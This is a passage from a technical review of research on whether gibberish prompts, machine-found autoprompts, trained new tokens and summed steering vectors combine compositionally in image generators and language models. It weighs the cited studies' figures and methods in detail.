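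*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) used this kind of matched caption with ordinary English words, generating twelve pictures per caption with DALL-E 2. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all twelve, and "a fish and an ingot" gave none. "A zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing in ten, but specifying a gravel street removed the crossing. Across ten pairs of captions like the zebra one, in which a thing named in the caption also alters something else in the picture, the unwanted property appeared in 92.5% of the pictures, against 6.6% for the controls. Even real words, then, influenced parts of the picture that the grammar should have kept separate. Fragments of gibberish could plausibly do the same, adding birds somewhere in the scene without acting as the subject of "eating".

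Side effects like these might also help test whether a gibberish string stands for a concept. Rassin and colleagues found that the prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both the bird and a construction crane, although it never used the word "crane". They take this as a sign that DALL-E 2 maps words to concepts before it draws them. If so, a gibberish string that stood for the bird should also add construction cranes to pictures of building sites, while a string that only produced pictures of long-necked birds might not.

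### Swapping the roles

Swapping the two strings in the caption, so that the bug string is the subject of "eating" and the bird string is its object, would test whether the strings act independently or combine as words in a sentence. If each string only adds its animal, the pictures should stay about the same. If the strings work as nouns and the verb assigns their roles, the pictures should show bugs eating birds.

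DALL-E 2 would probably have failed with real words, however. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared earlier ratings of DALL-E 2 with new ratings of its successor, DALL-E 3. For captions that used "on", "near" or "in", fewer than 40% of raters on average accepted a DALL-E 2 picture as a match, while more than 80% accepted a DALL-E 3 picture. But DALL-E 3 did significantly worse when the researchers swapped the roles in a caption, and the drop was especially large for "chasing", when a rabbit had to chase a tiger.

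Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the same weakness in five generators. They used a model to score how well each picture matched its caption and the reverse of that caption. For common arrangements, such as a cat chasing a mouse, DALL-E 3's pictures scored 88.3 against the right caption and 60.6 against the reverse. For uncommon ones, such as a mouse chasing a cat, they scored 68.9 against the right caption and 84.9 against the reverse. So the generators tended to draw the usual scene regardless of word order.

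A picture of birds eating bugs would therefore prove little about the gibberish if "bugs eating birds" gave the same picture. Malakouti and Kovashka also found a way around this problem. The generators could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is rare too, apparently because a boy chasing a mouse is not a familiar scene that they would draw instead. A fairer test of the bird string would use two captions, one in which it chases a boy and one in which a boy chases it, and compare the pictures with those from the same captions using "a bird".

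### Later generators

Nobody seems to have published a controlled repeat of the sentence test on a later generator. Daras and Dimakis asked whether Google's Imagen, which used a language model in place of CLIP, had a similar vocabulary, but they didn't test it. A short post by Weaviate, a database company, reports that the method still worked on DALL-E 3, where "cagama gur gerano" produced a fantasy creature. The post gives examples but no counts or controls. GPT-4 also sometimes rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it, so Fu and colleagues checked for this and tried again whenever the wording had changed. Without that check, the fantasy creature may have been GPT-4's interpretation of the gibberish.

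In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) ran a larger test of made-up words on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser built 200 words from letter clusters with loose associations in English, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush", and compared them with 100 random pronounceable words and 50 consonant strings. The model generated 16 pictures for each word. A word's score was the share of its pictures whose nearest match, among all 5,664 pictures in the study, came from the same word. A default image shared by many words would tend to lower this score, so the measure addresses that rival explanation.

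The built words averaged 0.37, the random words 0.21 and the consonant strings 0.14. If the pictures had nothing to do with the words, the score would be about 0.003, since only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures share a given picture's word. Even meaningless strings have fairly consistent effects, and one of the 50 consonant strings, "wtxmtb", scored a perfect 1. This partly supports Hilton's guess, since anybody who tries enough strings will find a few that always give the same kind of picture.

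Fraser credits sound associations for the results of the three constructed words that got a perfect score and passed a check for existing meanings: "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced dune buggies, and "broomix", which produced a cartoon character in the style of Asterix. But Fraser excluded "crashor" because it contains the word "crash". Applied evenly, that rule would also exclude "crashax" and "broomix", which contains "broom", leaving only "snudgeoid". Other evidence on sound is mixed. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) found strong signs that CLIP and Stable Diffusion associate particular sounds with particular shapes, while *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found that the result for CLIP depended on the method of testing and analysis.

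Every caption in Fraser's study consisted of "a" and one made-up word. The scores measure how consistent a word is by itself, and a lookup artifact could get a perfect score. It is still an open question whether the generator could correctly depict longer captions such as "a snudgeoid riding a bicycle" or "a bicycle falling on a snudgeoid".

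## Machine-found prompts and trained new words in language models

Open language models allow closer tests than DALL-E 2 did. Researchers can change one token of a nonsense string and check whether the model still writes the same sentence. They can also choose what a code should do, then search for a string or train a new word that does it. The objective they use in the search or training seems to affect how well the code later combines with other text.

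### How the search works

For a target text $t_1, \dots, t_m$, an autoprompt search looks for the prompt $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that minimises the loss

$$L = -\log P(t_1, \dots, t_m \mid p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

Ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can form roughly $10^{47}$ prompts, so the program can't try them all and uses gradients to shortlist swaps. With $g_i$ as the gradient of the loss at position $i$, replacing a token that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$ changes the loss by about

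$$g_i \cdot (e' - e)$$

This estimate takes so little compute that the program can make it for every token in the vocabulary. But it is rough, because a swap moves the embedding a long way and the gradient describes only small moves, so the program still has to run the model on some of the shortlisted swaps. The loss covers only one target text, so the search doesn't favour strings that would also work in other settings.

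Rakotonirina and colleagues generated their target continuations by having Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia. They discarded any passage whose continuation closely matched the actual Wikipedia text, since the model might have memorised it. The final set had 208 autoprompts of ten tokens each. Every autoprompt had a natural counterpart, a passage averaging about 39 tokens, that led to exactly the same continuation.

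### What the tokens of an autoprompt do

The researchers first removed tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the autoprompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. The film-review prompt that starts "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" loses half its tokens, leaving "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 47% of the removed tokens but only 24% of the kept ones. The search has to fill exactly ten places, so it probably fills some with tokens that don't affect the continuation.

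The last token could almost never be removed. The film-review prompt ends with a quotation mark. The natural prompt for the same continuation introduces a magazine critic and also ends with one. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within autoprompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary writing.

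Next, they replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training text. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The number of substitutes varied widely, with an average of 303 and a median of 15. Tokens with many substitutes are *fillers*, positions where some token is needed but it hardly matters which. Tokens with few substitutes are *keywords*, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

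Some replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In one autoprompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "making it the largest city in Arizona" to "making it the largest city in Canada". In another, replacing "feather" with "bands" changed "as if they were a single bird" to "as if they were a single band". Rakotonirina and colleagues call such cases "traces of compositionality" and tested whether they were typical, using word vectors to measure similarity of meaning. The replacement token was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

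If a token's meaning had no influence on which word changed, the two figures should be about the same, so the gap is evidence that single tokens contribute something of their own. But the gap is small, and in 41% of cases the replacement was not closer to the new word. The test also covers only about 3% of all replacements, chosen because the rest of the continuation did not change. And "Toronto" makes "Canada" more likely in almost any text, so the change could come from simple association, without any rule that combines the tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues say that the process looks nothing like natural syntax.

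### Ordinary prompts break in the same way

Rakotonirina and colleagues damaged natural English prompts in the same ways and got similar results, so these findings are not a reason to dismiss autoprompts. The table gives the effect of shuffling as a BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences the new continuation shares with the original.

| | Autoprompts | Natural prompts |
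|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can lose a token | 73% | over 99.5% |
| Average number of tokens removed | 2.6 of 10 | 23.8 of 39 |
| BLEU after shuffling all remaining tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The natural prompts also had fillers and keywords, and depended even more heavily on their last token. Shuffling ruined both kinds of prompt even when the last token stayed in place, so neither is just an unordered set of keywords. This may be partly because shuffling separates the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. The researchers found similar patterns in five other models, although in the one model tuned to follow instructions, only 27% of the autoprompts could lose a token.

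Failing to survive damage is therefore weak evidence that an autoprompt is a lookup artifact, because English sentences often fail the same test. The measure is also strict, since a shuffled natural prompt gets almost no credit if it leads to a sensible continuation in different words.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, seem to describe much more fragile strings. They searched for 20-token prompts on Llama-2 and Vicuna models, and found that removing or replacing one random token broke over 70% of those that had worked. The two results are compatible because the other study counted a token as replaceable if any of 10,000 substitutes worked. The median was 15 working substitutes, so for half the tokens, a random replacement had at most a 0.15% chance of leaving the continuation unchanged. Cherepanova and Zou also found less direct keywords. Their prompts shared only about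 two tokens with the target text on average, but those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets.

A model may process the two kinds of prompt differently even when damage affects them similarly. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared pairs of natural and machine-found prompts that led to similar outputs. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart using only a small number of entries in the activation at the last token, so the machine-found prompts are not exact synonyms of their natural counterparts inside the model. Setting those entries to zero usually affected both kinds about equally, which suggests that the machine-found prompts don't especially rely on them. But a difference that has no effect on one continuation could still have an effect in another context.

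None of these experiments tested whether a whole autoprompt keeps its effect inside a longer text. They show that some of an autoprompt's tokens contribute in a roughly predictable way, but not whether the whole string works as a unit.

### Strings that stand for a sentence

A different search goal makes that test possible. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for strings from which a model could recover a given sentence $S$. Their search chooses the string $x$ that maximises

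$$\sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where $M$ ranges over two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over tasks such as translating the string into natural language. One target sentence was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The resulting string includes "seastar", "collected", all three numbers, and a lot of stray code and punctuation.

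The researchers then asked the models ordinary English questions about what the strings described. The search had never used these questions, so each pairing of string and question was a held-out combination. One test set, SynContextQA, had 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, had 100 fairly easy school maths problems. As a baseline, the models also received the original words shuffled, with exclamation marks inserted. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the two models used in the search and five others, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

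| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled words | Found string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Maths problems | Used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Maths problems | Others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The strings work with new questions and in models not used in the search. Duan and colleagues conclude that they contain "latent features" that many models can use, but their own analysis suggests a more ordinary explanation. When they removed tokens one by one, removing those that also occurred in the original sentence usually changed the activation most, and removing the others changed it little. As a model processed the question, its activations for the string also became more like those for the original sentence. The researchers infer that models filter out the noise and use context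 to determine how the remaining words fit together.

The search starts with the same shuffled words and exclamation marks as the baseline, so the important words are there from the first round and the search only has to keep them. Duan and colleagues report that results were much worse when they started without the original words and barred the search from using them. If the strings carried their meaning mainly in some hidden code, excluding those words should have hurt the results much less.

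On the maths problems, the strings found by the search still score twice as high as the shuffled words. These problems need binding, because Carly's total depends on which number of arms belongs to which animals. The search may restore some of the useful order, or find helpful substitutes. The string for "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" has the French "nouvelles" but not the English "new", which recalls Millière's made-up words. It also contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which might lead a model to treat the rest as a text to decode.

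Another comparison that seems to favour latent features is unfair. Duan and colleagues kept the 70% of tokens in each maths problem that most influenced the model, in their original order. Llama-3-70B, a large Meta model, then got only 24% right, against 75% with the found strings. But in their example, the shortened version of Carly's problem leaves out the number 14, which the found string keeps, and the problem can't be solved without it.

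The found strings therefore pass a test of composition, but mostly because they contain ordinary words, "starfish" and "14", that already combined with questions before the search began. Calling the whole string one new code would attribute to it abilities that its parts already had.

### Words trained on a frozen model

A new word has no such parts. Hewitt and colleagues started each new word's embedding as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single", then trained it on 2,100 examples in which the new word filled the gap in "Give me a ... answer". Training made an answer with the wanted property more probable relative to the model's usual answer. The rest of Gemma stayed frozen, so the new word could only trigger abilities the model already had.

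They measured success by how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{with the word} - \text{usual}}{\text{training examples} - \text{usual}}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for "single-sentence" averaged 1.2. On new questions, the word for single-sentence answers scored 98%. The average across seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, was 92%. The word for long answers scored lowest, at 36%.

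Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. The reply wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" among the synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer" instead, Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been given the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as another word but that people would not see as related to it. Another suggested synonym, "record", barely changed Gemma's average, which was 42.8 sentences.

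Such self-descriptions also test composition, because training had used the word only in requests for answers and never in questions about its meaning. Replacing the new word with the first synonym on the list scored an average of only 25%, and the best of them averaged 39%. Longer descriptions did much better, at 83%. The researchers produced these by asking Gemma twelve questions about each word and having a Gemini model condense the replies into an instruction.

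The starting embeddings may explain some of the failures. One word, initialized as a copy of "single", made the model use the word "like" far more often. The model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and those the researchers scored individually got 5% or less. The embedding seems to have kept its old meaning in questions about the word and had its new effect in requests that used it. A label based only on the requests would miss this. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), a follow-up comparing trained words with fine-tuning, reports that the model sometimes made up further words when asked about a new one.

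### Combining the new words, and negating them

Hewitt and colleagues also tested five of the words in new phrasings, with "not", and in pairs. They trained one version of each word on a single request and another on ten phrasings and six negated ones. Some of the ten joined the new word to an ordinary one, as in "both natural and ...", but none joined two new words. They trained a third version like the second, but added a penalty that kept the embedding from growing unusually long. For a negated word, they subtracted the score from 100%.

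| Request | One phrasing | Many phrasings | Many, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Several phrasings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |

The scores for a single negated word are less impressive than they look, because a model that ignored the request and answered as usual would get 100%. A score of 76% means that asking for an answer *without* the property still moved the model's answers about a quarter of the way towards that property.

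If each word in a pair counts for half of the score, the baseline is 50%, which a model would get by following one word perfectly and ignoring the other. The words trained on one phrasing scored 52%, so they may hardly have combined, although following both words halfway would give the same score. Training on many phrasings raised this to 76%, which requires a contribution from both words. But these words had about ten times as many training steps, so variety may not be the whole explanation. The penalty lowered the score for pairs to 54% while improving almost everything else, and Hewitt and colleagues don't say why. When one of the two words is negated, following both words or neither would give 50%, so the scores of 76% to 89% are fairly good evidence that "not" applied to the right word.

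In an earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers that Gemma itself rated highly, without any training on "not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused to provide one, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The average rating across 50 answers to each request was 3.8 out of 5 with "extremely" and 3.2 with "extremely not". The refusal suggests that "not" reversed the word's effect instead of just cancelling it, but confirming this would require the average rating for ordinary answers.

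New words can also take on grammatical roles. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model with trained embeddings for an invented noun, "wug", and its plural. The model produced the singular after "Today I fed one hungry" and the plural after "Today I fed three hungry". The one exception was "I drew four more", after which the model ended the sentence, as an English speaker might. These are only a few examples, but a code that could only trigger a stored answer would not behave this way.

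### Words trained together

In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained three new words, one each for short answers, answers with more numbers, and "likely" answers. An answer counted as likely if a stronger Gemini model gave it a higher probability than a reference answer. The three goals conflict, since short answers have less room for numbers. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model, without the new words, a prompt with five examples of each combination of goals.

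On "likely" alone, the new words succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples. The new words also did at least as well as the examples on every combination that included "likely". For "numerical" and "likely" together, the harmonic mean of the two success rates was 0.37 with new words and 0.20 with examples. For all three properties, it was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples. Without "likely", the examples did slightly better.

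However, the training data included every combination, from 289 examples of "short" with "likely" to 60 of all three, so only the questions were new. The experiment shows that several words can share a prompt without ruining each other's effects, but the model could have produced the same scores by storing a response to each combination. The word for "likely" also overlapped with the word for "short", since 63% of the answers it produced alone counted as short. But only 4% of answers were short when the request combined it with "numerical", so it wasn't just a second word for "short".

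### What the training rewarded

Autoprompts, strings that encode a sentence's meaning, and trained new words are each optimized for a different goal. An autoprompt only has to produce one continuation, by any means. A string from which a model can recover a whole sentence has to preserve most of the facts in it, and the model can then use those facts to answer questions that the search never used. A trained new word has to work with hundreds of different questions, so storing a response to any one of them helps little. These differences would explain why the second and third kinds of code do better in new settings. But the studies also used different models, measures and starting points, and the starting point clearly mattered for Duan and colleagues' strings.

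Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, varied the training conditions more carefully. They first taught a small Qwen model seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and then froze the model. Next they trained new words for two more operations. "Shift" moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. "Inverse polarity" turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, so 472 becomes 101. Each word consisted of 20 trained embeddings, placed where the operation's name would normally go. In each run, they left one of the familiar operations out of the word's training and later tested the word with it.

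They kept the number of training examples at 100,000 but varied how many operations an example could contain. The table shows accuracy on combinations with the operation left out, averaged over the choice of operation.

| Most operations in a training example | Inverse polarity, pairs | Inverse polarity, triples | Shift, pairs | Shift, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5% | 46% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% | 72% | 61% |
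| 3 | 85% | 65% | 72% | 69% |

A word trained alone on its operation often failed when combined with another word. Training it in combination with other words helped it work in pairings that were not in its training. The results varied a lot depending on which operation was left out, especially for inverse polarity when words were trained alone. Still, this comparison is the best evidence here that training conditions affect composition, because the model and the amount of data stayed the same.

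Two other comparisons support this explanation. With "add 1" left out, words of five or more embeddings were almost perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy with "add 1" rose at first as the words got longer, but fell beyond 20 embeddings, presumably because a longer code has more room to store the training combinations separately. The researchers also trained 20 embeddings that were placed at the front of every prompt instead of replacing the operation. These did equally well on familiar combinations but worse on new ones. A code put in a word's position may therefore benefit from the way the model already combines words.

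Berthon and colleagues also combined the two new words after training them separately, and the pair worked much better than showing the model examples of both operations. They got a similar result in ordinary language with words for two forms of argument that a small Llama model had struggled to use, although those prompts also included a definition and an example of each. The digit pairing doesn't test whether the model follows the order of the two words, because shift and inverse polarity turn 472 into 110 whichever comes first. Order does matter for sorting and shifting, since sorting 472 and then shifting it gives 724, while shifting it and then sorting gives 247. Sorting was among the operations left out of training, so at least some of the held-out pairs required the new word to do more than add its usual effect.

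## Adding steering directions together

A trained new word enters the model as text, so the model can combine it with other words in the ways it already combines words. Steering directions bypass this, because researchers add them straight to the activations. Each direction $v_k$ is usually the mean activation difference between paired examples with and without behaviour $k$. To steer towards several behaviours at once, one adds a weighted sum of the directions, with a strength $a_k$ for each:

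$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \sum_k a_k v_k$$

If the rest of the model were linear, the effects of any vectors would add up exactly, so adding vectors is a real test only at strengths that visibly change what the model writes.

### Two directions that overlap

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) built directions for five tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and measured how much the directions overlap using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. At layer 14, it was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

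We can draw the first pair in a plane, with both directions of length 1. Let "concise" be $(1, 0)$ and "expert" be $(-0.45, 0.89)$. Adding "concise" at strength 4 moves the activation 4 units along "concise". Adding "expert" at strength 4 as well gives a total push of

$$4\,(1, 0) + 4\,(-0.45, 0.89) = (2.2, 3.56)$$

which reaches only 2.2 units along "concise". The second direction has cancelled 45% of the first push, and the first has done the same to the second. "Casual" and "empathetic" would have the opposite problem, since each would reach about 5.8 units instead of 4.

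Differences in length make this worse. Ghasemi and colleagues found that among directions for personality traits in the same model, the longest at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If "expert" were 2.8 times as long as "concise", adding both with a weight of 4 would leave the activation at −1.04 along "concise", so steering toward a concise expert would push the model away from conciseness.

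Someone who knows the overlap can correct for it. If both directions have length 1, adding each at a strength of about 7.3 gives a push of 4 units along both. But the total push is then 7.6 units long, compared with 5.7 if the directions were at right angles, and long pushes cause other problems.

The effects of two directions can add even when the directions overlap. "Expert" at strength 4 moves the activation −1.8 units along "concise" even when used alone, so adding the separate effects correctly predicts the combined movement of 2.2 units along "concise". The label "expert" describes only part of what the direction does, so a fair test should measure each direction's effect on every behaviour in the combination, not only the one in its label.

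### Tasks that added up, and behaviours that didn't

One early success involved tasks. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one of these *function vectors* makes the open model GPT-J copy the first item (Italy), another makes it name the first country's capital (Rome), and a third makes it copy the last item (France). Todd and colleagues then made a vector for the last country's capital (Paris) by arithmetic, with no examples of that task:

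$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

They did the same for seven other tasks. The table gives the accuracy on five of the eight.

| Task, on the last item of a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples of the task | Vector made by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
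| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Change present tense to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate English into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The vector made by arithmetic beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though once by a single percentage point. The arithmetic is the same as in word analogies, but Linzen's main objection doesn't apply, because neither "France" nor "Rome" is the right answer. A different shortcut is possible, because the last country is also the closest one to the answer. The model may therefore favour it anyway, and the difference between the two "first" vectors might give the right answer without "last copy".

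Todd and colleagues suggest that the method works when the model has separate mechanisms for selecting a word and transforming it, so that each vector can trigger one of them. The failure with French shows that this separation doesn't always hold. In their other tests, a vector for translating single words worked about 45% of the time, so the model did have a usable code for translation.

Broader behaviours were harder to combine. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, built directions in Llama 2 7B Chat for short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They merged all five into one vector by taking the sum or the mean, with or without tuned weights, and then added or subtracted the result, which gave eight variants. Only short-sightedness still shifted substantially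 in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way, falling when they added the merged vector and rising when they subtracted it. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

This is partly expected, because averaging five vectors cuts each to a fifth of its strength, and the sycophancy direction had almost no effect even alone. Adding each direction at a different layer worked better. The short-sightedness and wealth-seeking directions then had about the same effects as they did separately, but the effects on agreeableness and immigration were weaker and less stable.

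### Summed directions against trained tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) compared sums of steering directions with codes that enter the model as tokens in its input. They chose 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in German, in 70 to 90 words or in lower case. They kept the model frozen and trained a new token for each behaviour to match the effect of a written instruction on the model's output.

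They then froze these tokens and trained a joining token, which goes between two others and is meant to work like "and". They trained it on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences) had their own tokens but were left out of this training. In the table, "held out" means that at least one behaviour came from these four. An answer counts as correct only if it shows every requested behaviour. The model is Qwen3-8B.

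| Method | Familiar pairs | Held-out pairs | Familiar triples | Held-out triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering directions | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Tokens placed side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Tokens with the joining token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |

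The first row is an unfair test of adding directions together. Radevski and colleagues added every direction at layer 10 with the same multiplier, 3.0, and the outputs were broken text. Exact word counts are also hard to produce by adding a fixed vector. A sum can't succeed if its parts fail alone, so we can learn little about composition from the 1.6% without knowing how often each direction works by itself.

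The row for tokens placed side by side shows that most of the ability to combine was there before anyone trained a rule for it. Those tokens had no training in combination, so even the "familiar" pairs were new. Used alone, the tokens for the 11 behaviours worked 94.7% of the time on average. If two of them succeeded independently, both would succeed in about 90% of answers. Side by side, they succeeded in 81.3%, and the joining token raised this to 90.9%, roughly what independence predicts.

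Like Duan and colleagues' strings, the tokens may combine well because they stayed close to ordinary words that already combined well. Each token started as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. After training, the closest word to the French token was still "French", and the tokens for length were closest to numbers such as "50" and "70".

The tokens' lead over written instructions also depends on the model. On held-out pairs, the tokens scored 5.1 percentage points higher than instructions in Qwen3-8B, but between 2.5 points lower and 2.6 points higher in six other models.

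### A new language and a shorter answer

Adding steering directions together is more likely to work if each direction is tuned first. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) chose a layer and a strength for each direction based on how well it performed on its own. They derived the language directions from the difference between texts in English and in another language, and the conciseness direction from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added the language direction at layer 6 and the conciseness direction at layer 14.

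The test used 70 English questions, nine target languages and four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues scored the answers for language, shortness and relevance, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7.

Steering's average scores were generally below those of a plain written request in all four models, and the results varied a lot between languages. The paper lists as a success this answer, given here in translation, to a question about how vaccination works and what herd immunity is: "Vaccines protect against infections: No infection: No illness, no pain." The answer is short and in German, but it has grammatical mistakes and never mentions herd immunity.

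Kang and colleagues suspect that the language and conciseness directions overlap, because the two have a slight positive similarity in later layers. Combining the language direction with one that reduces refusals worked better than prompting, and those two directions were closer to orthogonal. They conjecture that directions may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well.

The toy example makes overlap doubtful as the main explanation. A slight overlap should change each push only slightly, and a positive overlap strengthens both pushes instead of cancelling them. The researchers also added the two directions at different layers, so their similarity late in the model isn't the overlap between the added vectors. The similarity was higher for languages that need more tokens per text, and Kang and colleagues think this may partly reflect sequence length rather than a shared behaviour.

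### Strengths that respond to the context

A constant push is the same size whether or not the text already shows the behaviour. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, replaced the constant with a *gate*, a small formula that computes the strength from the current activation:

$$a_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

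Training adjusts $w_k$ and $b_k$ at every layer but leaves the directions and the model unchanged. The gate could help by adjusting the size of the push to each text. For example, if $v$ is a formality direction of length 1 and the gate is $a(h) = 5 - v \cdot h$, the activation always ends up 5 units along $v$, so a text that is already formal gets a smaller push towards formality than a casual one.

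Gurgurov and colleagues paired each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours, such as humorous, serious, formal and informal, for a total of 126 pairs. The scores below are averages over these pairs and nine models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| First gate fixed, second trained beside it | 78.3 |
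| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

The baseline is probably a harsh test of adding directions. It adds each direction at every layer with the same strength, so the effects accumulate through the model, whereas Kang and colleagues added each direction only once. Still, constant strengths averaged 74.8 on single behaviours and languages, so most of the problems arose when two directions were active together.

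In Llama-3.1-8B, gates trained separately had the same sign at 71% of the layers and tokens checked, but gates trained together had the same sign at only 39%. At most positions, then, one jointly trained gate pushed towards its behaviour while the other pushed away from its own. Joint training also increased how much the gates were active at the same time. The best results therefore didn't come from the two steady contributions one would expect if each direction worked like a word with a fixed meaning.

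The directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so overlap can't explain much of the improvement. Gurgurov and colleagues also report the length of the combined push divided by the sum of the two separate lengths. This ratio was 0.74 for constant strengths and 0.79 for jointly trained gates, and they interpret the increase as less cancellation. But two equal pushes at right angles give 0.71 with no cancellation, and unequal ones give more, so the increase may only mean that one push was often much larger than the other.

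### Activations outside their normal range

The later layers of a model learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. Adding a large enough sum of steering directions can shift an activation to a value that ordinary text never produces, and the later layers may then process it badly even if every direction is labeled correctly.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give a bound on how fast such errors can grow. They start from small trained changes to a model's weights, one for each behaviour, and ask how well a sum of vectors can imitate them. For a list of strengths $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, the activation at a later layer is

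$$h(s) = h(0) + \sum_k s_k v_k + r(s), \qquad \lVert r(s) \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert s \rVert^2$$

where $r$ is the error of the sum and $M$ limits how sharply the layer's response curves as the strengths change. With one behaviour at strength 1, $\lVert s \rVert^2$ is 1. A second behaviour at strength 1 makes it 2, and doubling both strengths makes it 8. The permitted error therefore grows faster than the push. Each $v_k$ in this formula also depends on the input, so using one average vector for all inputs adds a second error, which a gate might partly correct.

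Measurements from the gate experiments fit this account. Gurgurov and colleagues used the model's activations under written instructions as a reference, and measured how far each method's activations differed from them along the steering directions. For combined behaviours, the average difference was 8.9 without steering, 10.6 with constant strengths and 4.4 with jointly trained gates. The constant sums overshot the reference by more than the unsteered model fell short of it. They also lowered accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions testing general knowledge, where guessing would score about 31%. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant direction, 41.6% with a sum of constant directions and 63.9% with jointly trained gates.

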